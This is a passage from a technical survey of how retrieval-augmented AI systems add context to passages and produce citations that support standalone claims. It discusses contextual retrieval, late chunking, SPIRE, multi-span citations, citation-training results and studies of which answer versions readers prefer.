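Anthropic keeps the wording of the passage and puts a short description in front of it. A small Claude model receives the whole document and the passage, then writes a description of 50 to 100 tokens. For the ACME passage, the model adds that the text is from a filing on ACME's performance in the second quarter of 2023. Adding these descriptions cost an estimated $1.02 per million document tokens in 2024.

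Anthropic measured how often a relevant passage was missing from the first 20 results. Adding descriptions to passages before embedding them cut this from 5.7% to 3.7%. Also using the descriptions in a word-matching search lowered it to 2.9%, and then having another model re-sort the results lowered it to 1.9%. The last two improvements are not all due to the descriptions, since word matching and re-sorting can help a search without them. Adding a general summary of the document to every passage helped very little. Anthropic did not test whether citations to the passages supported the answers.

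Late chunking adds context without adding any words. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a study of legal search, distinguishes it from Anthropic's method in this way: one works on the embeddings and the other on the text. Normally, software splits a document and then embeds each passage separately. In late chunking, as *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) describes it, the embedding model reads all the passages together and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The software then averages the vectors within each passage:

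*v*ₖ = (1/|*C*ₖ|) Σ *h*ᵢ, over all tokens *i* in *C*ₖ.

Here *C*ₖ is the set of tokens in passage *k*, *h*ᵢ is the vector for token *i*, and *v*ₖ is the vector for the passage. Because the model has processed the surrounding text, the vector for "the company" can reflect that the company is ACME.

Late chunking requires the document to fit in the model's context window. According to *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025), Jina-embeddings-v2, a model used for late chunking, can process up to 8,192 tokens at once. A long financial filing would exceed that limit and have to be split, which might put the company's name in a different part from the revenue figure.

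Late chunking can only help the system find a passage. It leaves the passage's text unchanged, so it can't change whether the passage supports a claim. The model that writes the answer and anyone who follows the citation still read "the company".

### Leading the reader back to the original words

Rewritten or enriched text is no longer a quotation. The ACME description, for example, also includes a figure from elsewhere in the filing, the previous quarter's revenue of $314 million. A model could add 3% to that figure and write that revenue in the second quarter was about $323 million. A reader can't check this if the answer cites only the original passage, which doesn't contain the $314 million. If the answer quotes the description instead, the reader is relying on a sentence that a model wrote.

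Anthropic suggests telling the model which part is added context and which is the passage. That should help, but a citation also needs to lead to the page of the filing that gives the earlier revenue and the page that names the company.

Some checkers would reject a quotation from a rewritten document. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes by AI research agents, uses a model to pick the smallest set of source spans that support a statement. Software then rejects any span that doesn't match the source exactly. In the gravity example, it would correctly reject "The basketball's space-time trajectory" because the original has "Its".

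*SPIRE* (Rainey, Acar and Sezer, 2026) avoids the problem by storing addresses instead of text. The software treats a web page as a tree of sections, paragraphs, lists and table cells, and gives each sentence an address in that tree. When it embeds or displays a sentence, it adds the page title and the headings above it. An item in a nested list also gets the labels of the items it belongs to, and a table cell gets its row and column labels. All of the added words come from the page, and the address still points only to the sentence, so the software can distinguish the evidence from the added context.

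They tested this on 400 questions from each of two datasets. A judge model decided whether each citation was helpful for answering the question:

| What the system cites | HotpotQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without added context | 13.8% | 41.0% |
| Sentences with titles, headings and labels | 21.5% | 61.5% |
| The same, after a language model picks the relevant evidence | 65.5% | 81.3% |

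This is closer to a test of citations than the retrieval studies are, but a helpful citation doesn't necessarily support a claim, and there was no written answer to compare it with. The added context also changed which sentences the system found, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making the sentences easier to understand. Context also takes up space. On HotpotQA, adding titles and headings reduced the number of helpful citations that fitted into 1,000 tokens from 836 to 479.

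SPIRE does not resolve pronouns. In one of its examples, the question is who described the Analytical Engine, and the excerpt has the heading "Background" and two sentences: "Ada Lovelace wrote the first algorithm. Her notes described the Analytical Engine." Rainey and colleagues expect the model to select only the second sentence, so the citation leaves out the name that answers the question unless the page's title supplies it.

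### Combining two spans in one citation

The missing name can be a second quotation. Suppose an answer states that the Tarnby footbridge cost £3,000. The citation could contain:

- **a main span**, "It opened in 1904 and cost £3,000", which gives the price, and
- **an identifying span**, "Ruth Calder designed the Tarnby footbridge", which comes directly before it in the article and shows what "it" is.

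The main span and the identifying span together support the claim, but neither does alone. Both are exact quotations, so nothing has to be rewritten and the reader can find them in the article.

Combining spans can also create false support. The article's fourth sentence, about the road bridge, is "It opened in 1911 and cost £11,000." If a system joined this to the first sentence, the citation would read: "Ruth Calder designed the Tarnby footbridge … It opened in 1911 and cost £11,000." Every word is in the article, so an exact-match check would pass, but the footbridge did not cost £11,000. The ellipsis omits the sentence that introduces the road bridge, so "It" seems to refer to the footbridge.

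A system should therefore keep the position of each span and check what the pronoun refers to in the full text before joining the spans. Readers are also less likely to be misled if the system highlights both spans in the article, where they can see the text in between.

### Citations that are meant to be short and sufficient

Chen, Li and colleagues trained models to produce citations like the one in their Great Barrier Reef example, which pairs a date with the clause that names the reef. They started with examples that people had annotated and used larger models to generate more. They then used a "credit model", trained on the human-annotated examples, to filter out the poor ones.

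The score measures how many words a model's citation shares with a human one. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.46 before training and 0.73 after. A trained Llama model scored 0.65, compared with 0.53 for LongCite, a similar model trained to cite whole sentences.

Word overlap is a poor test of whether a citation is sufficient. Suppose the human citation consists of "The Great Barrier Reef" and "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981", which together contain 12 different words. A model that cites only the second part includes 8 of the 12 words and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8. That F1 would be higher than the trained model's average, even though the citation doesn't identify the reef.

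GPT-4o also rated each citation on accuracy, conciseness and readability, and the trained Qwen model's rating rose from 0.48 to 0.76. This is somewhat better evidence, because GPT-4o saw the question and answer. But the rating combines the three qualities, and a citation can become more concise by dropping the name. Chen, Li and colleagues did not test whether the citations supported standalone claims when taken out of the document. *LAQuer* ran that kind of test on other short spans, and support often fell sharply.

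*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) has the same tension in its instructions, which call for the "shortest meaningful spans that stand on their own" and forbid changing a single character. If the only sentence with the relevant fact begins with "it", no exact quotation from that sentence can stand alone. The instructions allow several spans, so a model can meet both requirements by adding one that names what "it" refers to. But they don't tell the model to do this, and a model selecting the shortest possible evidence may well leave the name out.

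### Asking for self-contained answers

Prompts for cited answers seldom need much change to ask for sentences that stand alone. The prompt in *VeriCite* (2025) is typical. It requires a source for every factual claim and at least one cited passage in each sentence, but it doesn't require the model to name the subject of each sentence. "He was 25 years old", followed by a citation, would satisfy it. A developer could add a line asking for the full name and any necessary date in every sentence.

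Training for better citations doesn't necessarily solve this either. In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an answer and identify its sources at the same time. Their method gives each source document a short label. As the model writes each word, the software uses the score the model assigns to each label as a possible next token to estimate how much that document contributed. It then combines the scores for each statement and cites the highest-scoring documents.

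This could make a citation a better guide to where the model got its information. But the training covers writing the answer and identifying the right documents, so it doesn't specifically teach the model to replace "he" with a name. The citations also point to whole documents, which avoids short spans but gives the reader more text to search.

The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing self-contained writing. They told every model to write claims that stand alone, but many of the quotes did not fully support the claims, so self-contained claims don't guarantee better evidence. They did not test the models without this instruction, so the study doesn't show how much it helped.

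No one has yet tested whether asking a model for self-contained sentences makes them better supported by their citations once they are extracted from the answer. In a fairly simple experiment, a model would answer the same questions with and without the instruction, and a checker would compare each sentence, on its own, with its cited span. Researchers would also have to rewrite the sentences from the ordinary answers to stand alone and check those versions, because a sentence that doesn't name the person it describes can pass when the cited span is about someone else. Without this check, a lower score for the self-contained answers might only mean that fewer of their sentences passed wrongly.

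### What readers prefer

Self-contained sentences are useful only if people are willing to read them. Choi and colleagues showed raters 150 factual questions with two versions of the answer and asked which they preferred. They collected about ten ratings per question for each comparison. The versions were the original Wikipedia sentence, a human rewrite that stood alone, and the whole paragraph:

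| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference | Odds of preferring the first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or original sentence | 730 | 426 | 364 | 2.3 (1.5 to 3.7) |
| Rewritten sentence or paragraph | 850 | 456 | 234 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.7) |
| Original sentence or paragraph | 741 | 505 | 274 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.2) |

The odds come from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between questions. They leave out raters who had no preference. Raters preferred the rewritten sentence to both alternatives, but their tastes varied widely. Some consistently chose short answers and others longer ones.

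Results also varied by question. One question asked when the ballad "The Rising of the Moon" was written. The rewritten sentence gave the date and added that it was an Irish ballad about a battle between the United Irishmen and the British Army. Raters strongly preferred the paragraph to this sentence, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the irrelevant addition. But raters also preferred the paragraph to the original sentence, which lacked the addition. The paragraph was only two sentences long and also gave the date of the ballad's first known publication, which may be what raters liked.

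Another question was when England last reached the quarter-finals of the World Cup. Raters preferred a rewrite that named the England national football team and gave the years 2002 and 2006, although it never mentioned the World Cup. They could see the question on the screen, so they could tell which tournament the rewrite meant. Their preference is good evidence about what makes a clear answer to a question, but not about whether the sentence would make sense without the question.

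The study's design also favored rewriting. Choi and colleagues used only questions whose answer sentence needed editing and could be fixed, and raters imagined reading on a small screen such as a phone, which favors a sentence over a paragraph.

Writing every sentence to stand alone can make a long answer repetitive. A ten-sentence answer about the Tarnby footbridge could give the bridge's full name ten times, along with the date or designer wherever a sentence needed them. The human rewrites in Choi and colleagues' test data were 23% longer than the originals on average, and Choi and colleagues did not ask raters to read a page of them. Making every sentence stand alone would also lose much of the cohesion that references to earlier sentences provided in the Attribute First experiments.

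A system can show the reader one version of an answer and give the checker another. The model could write ordinary prose, with pronouns, and produce a standalone version of each sentence at the same time. The software would show the prose and keep the standalone version for checking, or for a reader who clicks on the citation or copies the sentence. This would lengthen the model's output. The system would also have to compare the two versions in case they disagreed, as it would if it rewrote the answer afterwards.
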